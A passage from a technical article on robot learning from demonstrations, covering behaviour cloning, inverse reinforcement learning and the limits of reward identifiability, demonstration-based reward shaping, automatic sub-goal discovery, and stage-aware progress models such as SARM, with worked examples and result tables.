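The proof applies only to fairly simple policies, which suggests that other kinds might avoid the problem. Many current robots use *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, or a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues tried both on a simulated system they had built to be difficult. Ordinary cloning drifted badly, the diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The researchers also prove that ordinary cloning is enough if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can avoid exponential error growth in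 the worst case.

These results help explain why cloning works better on modern robots than the older theory suggests, but they don't measure how much error still compounds in a large robot model. The parcel-packing robot of Su and colleagues is indirect evidence that some error still compounds, since its developers did not rely on demonstrations alone.

### Inferring a reward

A cloned policy reproduces actions without representing their purpose. If the cabinet stands half a metre further away, the recorded movements may be useless, but a reward for having the object in the closed drawer would still make sense. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover such a reward from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as finding the reward function that an expert is optimising, given the expert's behaviour and assuming it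 is optimal.

It is difficult to infer a reward from demonstrations because many rewards fit them. The table shows four that fit in the previous section's simplified drawer task, where γ = 0.9 and opening, placing and closing each take one action.

| Reward function | Open empty drawer | Close empty drawer | Put object in | Close drawer on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
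| Final reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Final reward and a small bonus | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Final reward and a potential | 0.9 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |

An expert who opens the drawer, puts the object in and closes it behaves optimally under all four reward functions. If every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. The last row uses the potential from the previous section.

Early methods added a rule for choosing among candidate rewards. Lecture slides by Mario Martin describe one that selects a reward under which the expert's action beats the second-best action by as much as possible. This rule excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

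Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the expert usually does well but not always. If actions have predictable results, the probability that the expert follows a path τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. Among all the distributions that match the expert's average behaviour, this one adds the fewest further assumptions.

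The reward in this model is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Training compares the demonstrations with the paths the model predicts. If drivers cover more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway goes up. Training ends when the demonstrations and predictions match on these features. The learner then does as well as the expert under any reward that is a weighted sum of them.

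Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route, computed from only the start and end of a trip, shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 78% for the best competing model. When actions have random outcomes, they multiply the formula by the probability of each transition, which is only an approximation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a later version that handles randomness properly.

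Features are obvious for taxi routes but not for camera images. *Adversarial imitation*, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, removes the need to choose them. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the expert's. Because the learner practises in the environment, it also gets feedback on the states that its own mistakes lead to. Unlike cloning, however, the method needs many rollouts.

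### What the inferred reward leaves open

More demonstrations do not remove all the ambiguity. As the previous section showed, a potential-based term adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every completed rollout from a given starting state. In the undiscounted case, this multiplies exp(R(τ)) in the maximum-entropy formula by the same factor for each of these rollouts, and dividing by Z cancels the factor. The expert's behaviour is therefore exactly as likely with the potential as without it.

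Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out precisely what demonstrations can and cannot reveal, assuming unlimited data. For an expert who acts optimally, and who sometimes takes each of the best actions if several are equally good, a candidate reward R₂ fits if and only if each state s can have a number Ψ(s) such that

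expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Ψ acts as the value function for the new reward. The small bonus in the table passes this test with Ψ = 1.92 for the closed, empty drawer, 1.8 for the open, empty drawer and 2 for the open drawer with the object in it. Closing the empty drawer gives 0.9 × 1.92 = 1.73, which is less than 1.8, as the condition requires.

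An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none, as long as worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value and β measures how careful the expert is. When the drawer is open and empty, closing it has A = −0.34 under the final reward alone and A = −0.07 with the small bonus. If β = 10 and the only other option is to put the object in, the expert closes the empty drawer about 3% of the time under the final reward alone and 33% of the time with the bonus. With enough recordings, one could therefore tell the two rewards apart.

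The demonstrations would not distinguish the final reward from the same reward with a potential added, since closing the empty drawer loses 0.34 under both. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from this kind of expert can never reveal whether a reward has gained a potential-based term, or whether reward has moved between different outcomes of the same action without changing the average. No number of demonstrations can therefore settle whether the expert values an open drawer for itself or only as a way of finishing.

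This ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the inferred reward in the same environment, because every reward that fits an optimal expert leads to an optimal policy there, but it can matter a great deal in a different environment. Suppose the learner has inferred the reward with the small bonus, and the new object is so slippery that only one attempt in four to put it in the drawer succeeds. From the open, empty drawer, trying until it works is worth 1.38, while closing and reopening the drawer forever is worth 1.42, so the best policy is to keep closing and reopening it. A reward that differed from the true one only by a potential-based shaping term would not have this problem, because the shaping theorem holds for any dynamics.

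Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the resulting state. If an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one do not constrain its expected reward there at all. In practice a learning method will favour simple rewards, which may well transfer, but that preference comes from the method rather than from the expert.

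Other kinds of data can narrow down the reward. If a person repeatedly compares short clips of behaviour, and makes fewer mistakes when the clips differ more in value, then in theory unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can occur. Such comparisons can therefore reveal more about the value of an open drawer than additional demonstrations can.

### Guiding exploration

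A learner can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the original final reward and using demonstrations only to find it sooner. The simplest way is to put the demonstrations in the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which some algorithms learn repeatedly. The buffer then contains successes from the start, so value can spread back from the final reward to earlier states, such as an open drawer, before the robot has completed the task itself.

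Nair and colleagues' block-stacking method worked this way. It also trained the policy to copy the expert, but only where the expert's action scored higher than the policy's by the learner's own estimates, so the expert's influence could fade as the learner improved. Nair and colleagues, like Salimans and Chen, also guided exploration by starting rollouts from demonstrated states.

A demonstration can also supply the potential for reward shaping. *Reinforcement learning from demonstration through shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) bases the potential on similarity to what the expert did. One way to measure similarity is a bell curve, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. With σ = 5 cm, the potential is 1 on the expert's path, 0.61 at 5 cm from it and 0.01 at 15 cm. Because the shaping reward is potential-based, a poor demonstration can slow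 learning but does not change which policy is best. Brys and colleagues report that their method learned much faster than the earlier algorithm HAT, needed far fewer demonstrations and handled flawed ones better.

A potential based on closeness to recorded states fades quickly with distance, so a robot half a metre from the path gets almost no signal. It also doesn't show which way to go along the path. Every recorded state has a potential of 1, so with γ = 0.98 the robot receives 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 for moving forwards, moving backwards or standing still. One solution is a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) trains a generative model on the demonstrations to provide this potential.

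Another option is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and use it as the shaping potential. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay, Brys and colleagues compared this with the bell-curve method on three small control tasks. The bell curve sped up learning by capturing local detail, while the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations. Ambiguity in the inferred reward is also less dangerous when it is used this way, because the final reward still determines the best policy.

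### Demonstrations from an imperfect expert

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) deals with the direction problem by giving the learner a target that changes at each step. It needs only one demonstration, which can be flawed and need not include the actions. At each step, the policy receives the current state and the state the expert reached at the next step. The potential is minus the distance between the two, so the learner earns reward for keeping up with the expert.

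The method also learns from rollouts that stray from the demonstration. It relabels the recorded steps as if the states the learner actually reached had been its targets. A learner that set out for one square and arrived at another still gets an example of how to reach the second square. The task reward stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under this scheme is also optimal for the original task, whichever targets the demonstration provides.

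The D-Shape experiments used square grids of up to 30 by 30, where the learner starts in one corner, must reach the opposite one and loses a point for every step. The flawed demonstrations ended at the wrong square, 2 to 12 steps from the goal. D-Shape learned the optimal route in every case, and faster than a learner that received the distance to the expert as a penalty. This simpler learner also found the optimal route when its penalty had a suitable weight. When the weight was too large, its return moved away from the optimum, because matching the expert was worth more than reaching the goal.

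Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that the potential accounted for much of the gain and the relabelling for most of the rest. Giving the policy the expert's next state did not help by itself.

The flaws in these demonstrations were fairly mild. On the 20-by-20 grid, the shortest route takes 38 steps, and the worst demonstration ended 6 steps from the goal, so most of its path was still useful. A robot demonstration can go wrong at the start, for example by gripping the object in a way that makes it impossible to place. The proof covers such cases in principle, but it doesn't establish how long the learner would take to unlearn what a misleading demonstration taught it. The grids also had a natural measure of distance between states, which camera images lack.

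### What the recordings leave out

Demonstrations usually contain only successes, partly because people discard the failures. The failed stacks that Nair and colleagues discarded, for example, would have shown how a careless release causes a collapse. A learner cannot infer from good releases alone how much room for error there was. Recoveries are missing for the same reason. A person can add some by starting demonstrations from awkward positions, such as with the gripper beside the handle or the object on its side. This also widens the range of states in the data, which helps cloning.

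The rewards of actions the expert did not take are harder to recover. Suppose a glass stands next to the cabinet and the expert never touches it. The recordings are consistent with a reward that ignores the glass and with one that subtracts a million points for breaking it. The reward for breaking the glass can be almost anything, as long as it isn't high enough to make the expert's route a mistake.

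A recording also does not show why the expert took a step. An expert who looks at the drawer before reaching for it may need to look or may just do so out of habit. A policy can learn to depend on a detail that merely accompanies the right action, a problem called *causal confusion*. If every expert opens the drawer before moving the object next to the cabinet, the recordings also cannot show whether the order matters. A single recording of an expert completing the task in the opposite order would show that it does not.

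## Finding sub-goals in demonstrations

A recording of the drawer task contains every state from start to finish, but it does not mark where one stage ends and the next begins. A person can watch each recording and add these marks. Several methods instead find the boundaries automatically or with occasional help from a person. They differ mainly in what they treat as the sign of a sub-goal.

### Sub-goals from the order of states

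*Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury, 2019) assumes that groups of states appear in roughly the same order in every demonstration, though the states within a group can come in any order. The user chooses the number of groups, and the program finds them. Paul and colleagues call each group a sub-goal, so a sub-goal here is a region that the learner passes through, not a condition it meets at one moment.

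The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each demonstration into equal parts. Label the states in the first part 1, those in the second part 2, and so on.
2. Train a classifier on these labels. It is a neural network that takes a single state and gives a probability for each sub-goal.
3. Relabel each demonstration to fit the classifier's probabilities as well as possible, without ever letting the labels go down.
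4. Train the classifier on the new labels and return to step 3, until hardly any labels change.

Equal division is a crude starting point because experts work at different speeds. If one expert fumbles with the drawer handle for half the recording, the states with the hand on the handle get two or three different labels. The classifier is trained on similar states from many demonstrations, so it tends to predict the label that most of them have.

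The relabelling uses *dynamic time warping*, a way of matching two sequences that run at different speeds. It matches the states of a demonstration to sub-goals 1, 2, 3 and so on, without skipping a sub-goal or going back. The misfit for each state is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the assigned sub-goal. The program picks the labelling with the lowest total misfit.

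### A worked example

Suppose there are three kinds of state, a, b and c, and two demonstrations, aabbcc and aaaaabbcc, the second from an expert who was slow to start. The table shows how the procedure divides the demonstrations into three sub-goals.

| Demonstration | Equal division | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| aabbcc | aa / bb / cc | aa / bb / cc |
| aaaaabbcc | aaa / aab / bcc | aaaaa / bb / cc |

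Equal division labels state a as sub-goal 1 five times and as sub-goal 2 twice. It labels state b as sub-goal 2 three times and as sub-goal 3 once, and it always labels state c as sub-goal 3. A classifier that learns these frequencies gives a probability of 5/7 that a belongs to sub-goal 1 and 3/4 that b belongs to sub-goal 2.

For the slower demonstration, the equal division has a total misfit of 6.57. The best labelling puts all five a's in sub-goal 1, which lowers the misfit to 3.86. The three sub-goals now cover 5, 2 and 2 states. In the next round, each kind of state has only one label, so the classifier predicts that label with certainty, relabelling changes nothing and the procedure stops.

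Here the program would have got the same result by giving each state its most probable label. The rule about order matters when an expert goes back. Given a third demonstration, aabaabbcc, the classifier would output 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Time warping doesn't allow the return to 1. It can label the early b as 1, for a misfit of 2, or the two a's after it as 2, for a misfit of 4, so it labels the b as 1.

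The procedure searches for labels that agree across demonstrations, and these may not match what a person would call a step. The boundaries move because the experts progress at different paces. If all the experts went through the same states at exactly the same pace, a flexible enough classifier could learn the equal division perfectly, and the program would stop after one round.

### From labels to a reward

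After training, the number of the most probable sub-goal for a state becomes that state's potential, Φ(s). Paul and colleagues number the sub-goals from 0 here, so the learner starts with a potential of 0. The learner receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the final reward. This extra reward doesn't change the best policy as long as the potential is also 0 where a rollout ends.

With γ = 0.99, moving from sub-goal 9 to sub-goal 10 earns 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.9. Staying in sub-goal 10 earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 at every step, so about nine steps without progress cancel the reward for getting there. In sub-goal 1, the penalty for staying is only 0.01 per step, so it takes about a hundred steps to cancel the reward. The penalty for staying grows with the number of the sub-goal, whether or not the later stages are quicker to complete.

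The rule about order applies only to the demonstrations. When the learner practises, its potential depends only on the classifier's output for the current state. A classifier given only camera images from the front cannot learn to tell the closed drawer at the end of the task from the closed drawer at the start, even though time warping gives them different labels.

The classifier also has to label states that no expert visited, and those labels can be badly wrong, so Paul and colleagues train a second network to recognise familiar states. It turns each state into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the demonstrated states as close as possible to one fixed point. If a new state's list is too far from that point, the program sets the state's potential to 0. A learner that moves from sub-goal 3 to an unfamiliar state loses 3, and gets 2.97 back when it returns. The learner therefore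 also gets no credit for progress along a route that no expert took.

### Tests on a ball maze and a walking robot

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a final reward of 1 for reaching the goal:

- In the ball maze, the learner tilts a board by one degree at a time to move a ball from the outermost ring to the innermost. It sees only an image of the board.
- In the open-field task, a four-legged robot called the Ant walks to the centre of a circle with a radius of 5 metres.
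- In the ant maze, the same robot walks about 12 metres from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other.

The learner had around 400 demonstrations for each maze and 250 for the open field. It first copied them by behaviour cloning, which alone gave a rather poor policy, and then switched to reinforcement learning with the sub-goal reward.

They compared the sub-goal method with three others that started from the same cloned policy. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with only the final reward. Another, AggreVaTeD, improves on cloning using an estimate of how well the expert would do from each state. The third used a similar estimate as the potential for reward shaping. None of the three showed any sign of learning on the two mazes. On the open field, reward shaping learned faster at first, but the sub-goal method later caught up.

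Paul and colleagues attribute the failures to poor estimates of value at the start of long tasks. This is plausible because, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.13 for an expert who needs 200 steps and to 0.018 for one who needs 400. If both start in the same state, a network learning that state's value gets two targets that differ by a factor of seven. Equal division instead gives that state the label 1 in both recordings.

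None of these competing methods used sub-goals, so the comparison doesn't show whether relabelling is worth the extra work. A reward based on the initial equal division, or on waypoints chosen by a person, might have done nearly as well. The ball maze provides some evidence that relabelling found real structure, because with four sub-goals the boundaries matched the four narrow passages the ball must go through. In the two ant tasks, which have no such passages, relabelling divided the path into roughly equal lengths.

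The check for unfamiliar states mattered most when the demonstrations were good. Expert policies for the ball maze plan well ahead and rarely visit some parts of the board. A learner trained on their recordings got stuck in the outermost ring without the check but solved the maze consistently with it. Recordings from a planning program that didn't look as far ahead covered more of the board, and a learner trained on those solved the maze even without the check.

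Paul and colleagues recorded their demonstrations from artificial experts, mostly policies that they had trained on dense rewards, and then withheld those rewards from the learner. Someone had therefore already designed a reward that worked for these tasks. The experiments show that a learner can get from recordings much of what the expert learned from a dense reward, but they don't show how well the method works with a few dozen recordings of people, who vary more in how they work.

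Results were more encouraging with an ant-maze expert whose training was stopped early. The expert's average return was only 0.0002, but the learner reached about 0.012 after 100 million steps. Cloning could not have achieved this, since it aims only to match the expert. For the sub-goals to work, the expert had to pass through the right regions in the right order, but not efficiently.

### How many sub-goals to use

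The number of sub-goals made hardly any difference in the ball maze and the open field, but in the ant maze, learning was much faster with ten or more sub-goals than with five. On the ant maze's 12-metre path, five sub-goals are 2.4 metres apart, a long way for a robot that is still learning to walk, and ten are 1.2 metres apart. The path across the open field is shorter, so five sub-goals there are only a metre apart.

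The right number of sub-goals also depends on how good the cloned policy is. If the policy can already cover 2 metres reliably, it will reach widely spaced sub-goals often enough to learn from them. With fewer demonstrations, cloning works less well and the learner needs more frequent rewards.

This suggests using too many sub-goals rather than too few, though the procedure can divide a task only so finely. Paul and colleagues report that the more the demonstrations differ in the order of their steps, as they will if the task allows several orders, the coarser the sub-goals it can find. Extra sub-goals also raise the potentials. With 15 sub-goals, the last has a potential of 14, compared with a final reward of 1, so a classifier that confuses early and late states can cause large swings in reward.

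### Changes in the motion

Another approach looks for moments when the way the robot moves changes. A gripper on its way to a drawer handle moves freely, and once it has hold of the handle, the gripper and the drawer move together. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, describe each stretch of motion with a linear rule,

xₜ₊₁ = Aᵢxₜ + noise

where xₜ is a list of measurements at time t, such as joint angles, and Aᵢ is a matrix that stays the same for as long as the motion keeps its character. A *transition* is a moment when one matrix gives way to another.

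To find the transitions, the program takes short windows of consecutive states from all the demonstrations and sorts them into clusters, each corresponding to one linear rule. It marks a transition wherever a demonstration passes from one cluster to another. It then clusters the marked states from all the demonstrations. If most experts change their motion near the drawer handle, the marked states form a tight cluster there, and that region becomes a sub-goal. The program orders the sub-goals by when the experts reached them.

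The user doesn't have to fix the number of sub-goals in advance, because the clustering method starts with a weak prior on the number of clusters and adjusts it to the data. The method also needs fairly few demonstrations, since it only has to detect that the motion has changed, not estimate the matrices accurately.

Krishnan and colleagues point out that a reward at the end of each stage is not enough, because it doesn't make the learner complete the stages in order. In the drawer task, the robot could collect a reward for the closed drawer before it had done anything.

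Their solution is to add one yes-or-no entry to the state for each sub-goal, recording whether the learner has reached it. They then apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to these extended states, so the inferred reward can differ from stage to stage. For example, the reward for a closed drawer can be zero until the entries for the open drawer and the placed object are both "yes", and high afterwards. The list of entries is much shorter than a full history of the rollout, and it is sufficient if success depends only on reaching the sub-goals in order.

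One test used a simulated car that has to park between two obstacles by pulling forward and then backing in. With this method, the car reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer time steps than with a single inferred reward for the entire task. The difference was greater when the car had no access to its speed, and the car with the single reward never reached the same success rate. At the same spot and angle, the car has to go forwards in one stage and backwards in the other, so its position and angle alone don't show which stage it is in. The memory of sub-goals supplies the missing information.

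In *SWIRL*, the same group (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) reports that a closely related method reached a success rate of about 60% in a third of the time steps that the single inferred reward needed, and with a fifth of the demonstrations that cloning needed. They also gave the method demonstrations of a surgical robot cutting along straight lines and tested how well it carried over to curved ones.

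Changes in motion do not always coincide with changes in the stage of the task. An expert who swerves around a cup changes direction without completing anything. If only one expert does so, the clustering can treat it as an exception, but that would be harder if the cup were in every expert's way. Paul and colleagues object that SWIRL also depends on measurements in which different stages are easy to tell apart. Joint angles and positions may work well enough, but camera images are much harder to use in this way, and their own classifier learns suitable features from the images.

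### Bottlenecks

A doorway between two rooms is a natural sub-goal because every route from one room to the other goes through it. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) look for such *bottlenecks* in the learner's own attempts. Their method favours regions that the learner often visits when it succeeds and rarely visits when it fails.

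Failed attempts are essential for identifying sub-goals. Suppose a learner reaches the other room in 10 attempts and fails in another 10. The starting square appears in all 20, so it doesn't distinguish successes from failures. The doorway appears in all 10 successes and perhaps one failure. If the learner had only the successes, as in a typical set of expert demonstrations, the starting square and the doorway would look equally important.

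The method also needs some successes to compare with the failures, and successes are rare on a long task with only a final reward. Paul and colleagues say this is why they start from expert recordings. A bottleneck is also a stricter definition of a sub-goal than theirs. In the drawer task, the open drawer is a clear bottleneck, but a robot walking across an open field has none until it reaches the goal.

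### Asking a person

People can often name the bottlenecks of a task, the states that every successful attempt has to pass through, without any calculation. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) use this knowledge to decide which further demonstrations the learner needs. A person first demonstrates the entire task once or twice and names these states as sub-goals. The learner infers a reward from the demonstrations, then tries to reach each sub-goal in turn.

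If the learner takes more steps on a stage than the smallest possible number plus an allowance that the designer sets, the person demonstrates only that stage. The program then infers a new reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour likely and the learner's failed attempts unlikely. This repeats until the learner can do the entire task. For example, if a robot reliably opens the drawer but drops the object, the person would give more demonstrations only of placing the object.

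Pan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a version that requested a full demonstration after each failure, and a version that used randomly chosen sub-goals. The tasks were finding a way through grids of three sizes and parking a car in a simulation with about 5,000 possible states. Their method generally needed fewer demonstrated steps to reach a given performance, though on the largest grid it was at first slightly worse than requesting full demonstrations.

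Random sub-goals worked on the 12-by-12 grid and failed on the 16-by-16 grid. Pan and colleagues suggest that on a small grid a random choice often lands close to a real bottleneck. These results are evidence that the position of the sub-goals matters in a maze with doorways. They are consistent with the ant experiments, where evenly spaced sub-goals worked well, because those sub-goals lay along the expert's path, while a random square may be nowhere near it.

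The reduction in the person's work is less certain. People chose the sub-goals in these experiments, but a shortest-path algorithm produced all the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues counted the demonstrated steps, not the time a person would spend thinking of sub-goals and waiting for the next request. The test for when the learner needs help relies on knowing the smallest number of steps, which is easy to compute on a grid but usually unknown for a robot arm. The ordinary method may also have been at a disadvantage. All methods trained for the same number of iterations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary method needed more because it had more data to learn from.

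### Cutting where a learned reward changes

*GORDON* first learns a reward for the entire task, then uses it to find the stages. For each frame of the demonstration videos, the program lists the objects in the scene with their types, positions and sizes, and the distances between them. A neural network turns this description into a point in an abstract space. The network is trained to place frames that show the same stage in different demonstrations close together, and the program must also be able to reconstruct the objects from the point.

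The reward is minus the distance between the current point and the average point for the last frames of the demonstrations. The description of each frame leaves out the robot, since its arm moves all the time, and gives double weight to objects that have moved. In a long task, this reward tends to rise in steps, for example when a box opens or a shoe lands inside it. The program cuts the demonstrations where the slope changes sharply, and the number of cuts determines the number of sub-goals.

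Each piece then gets its own policy and its own reward, which is based on the last frames of that piece. The policies run one after another. When the program detects that a stage is complete, a motion planner moves the arm to the starting position for the next policy.

The researchers tested this on four long simulated tasks. For each task, people recorded 25 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. In the three tasks the researchers plotted, the cuts were close to the points where the simulator registered the end of a subtask. The table gives the share of attempts that completed the full task.

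| Task | One hand-written reward | Hand-written reward for each stage | RoboHorizon | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 0.0% | 62.5% | 48.2% | 95.0% |
| Put shoes in a box | 0.0% | 68.7% | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 0.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 56.2% |
| Empty a container | 0.0% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 64.8% |
| Average | 0.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 74.4% |

In RoboHorizon, a language model divides the task and writes the rewards. Its figures come from its own publication and a different version of the tasks, so they are only a rough comparison. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 39.9 percentage points over five runs for the drawer task with hand-written stage rewards.

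The two columns with hand-written rewards show how much dividing the task into stages helped, since a single reward never led to a completed task. But dividing the task also has other advantages. Each separate policy starts training in situations like those at the end of the previous stage, so the robot can practise placing a shoe before it has learned to open the box. Starting from states in the demonstrations had a similar advantage in the block-stacking experiments of Nair and colleagues. The motion planner also makes it somewhat easier to get from one stage to the next.

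GORDON outperformed the hand-written stage rewards, but the rewards within the stages differed too, so its lead does not show that it found better places to cut. In the shoe-packing task, with the learned distance as its only reward, the robot opened the box in 86.4% of attempts, placed the first shoe in only 2.5%, and never completed the full task. It also needed a reward for finishing each stage, which came from a small classifier trained to recognise the last 3% of each piece. The robot then placed the first shoe in 98.8% of attempts and completed the full task in 81.5%. A designer who has good sub-goals therefore still has to give the learner a reliable signal that it has reached one.

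These results also depend on the simulator supplying the objects' exact positions, sizes and types, which a physical robot would have to work out from camera images. With random errors of about a centimetre in the positions, the learned reward still separated successful recordings from failed ones, but the researchers did not report training policies with those errors. The drawer task was also simpler than the one with three stages, because the robot only had to open the drawer and put the item in. Closing the drawer again would be a harder test for a reward based on distance from the final scene, because the robot would first have to open a drawer that is closed in that scene.

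## Stage and progress models for robots

A *progress model* is a neural network that takes video of a robot at work and estimates how much of the task is complete, usually as a number from 0 to 1. Increases in this number can serve as intermediate rewards or show which parts of a demonstration are worth copying. Unlike GORDON, most progress models work from camera images and don't need the exact position of every object. But to train one, somebody has to decide the right number for each frame of the training videos.

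### Elapsed time as a label

Elapsed time is the progress label that takes the least work to produce. Frame t of a demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this label for the expert recordings among its million training videos. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call temporal order the most common source of automatic labels and point out that such labels assume a fairly close relationship between progress and time.

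Assuming that progress is proportional to elapsed time does little harm when the task is to pick up a cup, but *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it fails for folding a T-shirt. The robot has to flatten the shirt first, which can take a few movements or many depending on how the shirt landed. Suppose one person flattens the shirt in 20 seconds and folds it in 80, while another takes 80 seconds to flatten it and 20 to fold it. The same flattened shirt is then labelled 0.2 in one recording and 0.8 in the other. *SARM* reports that labels for identical states do vary this much. A network that minimises squared error on these two recordings will predict 0.5 for the flattened shirt, which matches neither label.

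### Labels tied to stages

SARM, short for stage-aware reward modeling, measures progress using stages labeled by people instead of elapsed time. Chen and colleagues listed the stages of T-shirt folding, and annotators used overhead video of each demonstration to mark the first and last frame of every stage. The annotators discarded incomplete recordings. They also flagged serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, and the researchers excluded those recordings from training.

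The program then calculates α(k), the average share of a recording that stage k takes up. A frame in stage k gets the label

y = P(k−1) + α(k)τ

where P(k−1) is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages, and τ rises from 0 to 1 between the start and end of the current stage. If three stages have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the middle of stage two gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, however long this particular person took.

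The table shows the average shares in 500 T-shirt recordings.

| Stage | Share of time | Label at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A flattened shirt now gets a progress value of 0.35 in every recording. The researchers also annotated 200 other recordings with a finer list of eight stages, and a flattened shirt also got 0.35 in those.

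Time still affects the labels in two ways. Folding counts for eleven times as much as grabbing the shirt because it takes eleven times as long, although duration is a poor measure of difficulty or importance. Within a stage, τ is elapsed time, so a person who spends the first half of the flattening stage tugging at the shirt to no effect still gets half the credit for flattening it. This error stays within the stage, so here it is at most 0.25.

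### From video to a score

SARM uses two networks with the same basic design. Each receives the first image of the recording, eight more images taken a second apart, and the robot's joint positions. The stage network gives a probability for each stage, and the program picks the most probable one. The progress network also receives this stage and estimates τ. The program then puts the stage and τ into the formula above.

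A wrong stage can therefore distort the score more than a wrong τ. Halfway through flattening, the correct score is 0.225. If the stage network predicts folding instead, the score is at least 0.35, whatever the progress network estimates.

Finer stages did not make up for fewer recordings. The researchers held back a tenth of each set of recordings for testing. They also tested how well each model's scores could be used to sort 36 real rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures. A model trained only on the 200 recordings with eight stages got 20 right. One trained only on the 500 recordings with five stages got 32 right, and the full model, trained on both sets, got 35. The two sets contain different recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of stages.

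### Rewound video

The correct progress score almost never falls during a successful demonstration. A network trained only on successes has no examples of a robot undoing its work, and may give a high score to any clip from late in a rollout.

ReWiND, a progress model from 2025, gets around this by running part of a video backwards. A training clip might show frames 1 to 8 of someone folding a sleeve, followed by frames 7, 6 and 5. The progress labels rise over the first eight frames and fall over the last three, as if the person had started to unfold the sleeve. SARM also adds up to four rewound frames to its clips.

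The table gives the number of correct classifications in the test on 36 rollouts, which contained twelve of each kind.

| Progress model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| SARM without rewound video | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |

When trained without rewound video, SARM scored some failed and partly successful rollouts too highly. It still did as well as the full model on unseen demonstrations (a mean squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.009), so testing only on demonstrations would not have shown the benefit of rewinding.

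The technique mainly produces failures that look like a success in reverse. For example, a reversed video of a robot picking up a screw shows the robot carefully putting it down rather than dropping it. Zhang and colleagues warn that artificial failures must be physically plausible, or they may introduce artefacts that a policy can exploit.

### Copying the useful parts of a demonstration

Chen and colleagues mainly use SARM's score to improve behaviour cloning. Ordinary cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, including the fumbles. Their version compares the score before and after each chunk of 25 actions, which lasts a little under a second, and weights the chunk as follows:

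- If the score rises by more than 0.01, the weight is 1.
- If it falls, the weight is 0.
- If it rises by less than 0.01, the weight depends on how the gain compares with other chunks. An average gain gets 0.5.

A person who progressed at a steady 0.01 per chunk would fold the shirt in about a minute and a half. Only the fastest 5% of the demonstrations were that quick.

The researchers used 200 hours of T-shirt demonstrations of uneven quality to fine-tune π0, a large pre-trained robot policy, in four ways. They tested each policy 12 times from a flattened shirt and 12 times from a crumpled one.

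| Training method | Successes from flattened | Successes from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all recordings | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Plain cloning, recordings under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted cloning with ReWiND scores | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted cloning with SARM scores | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

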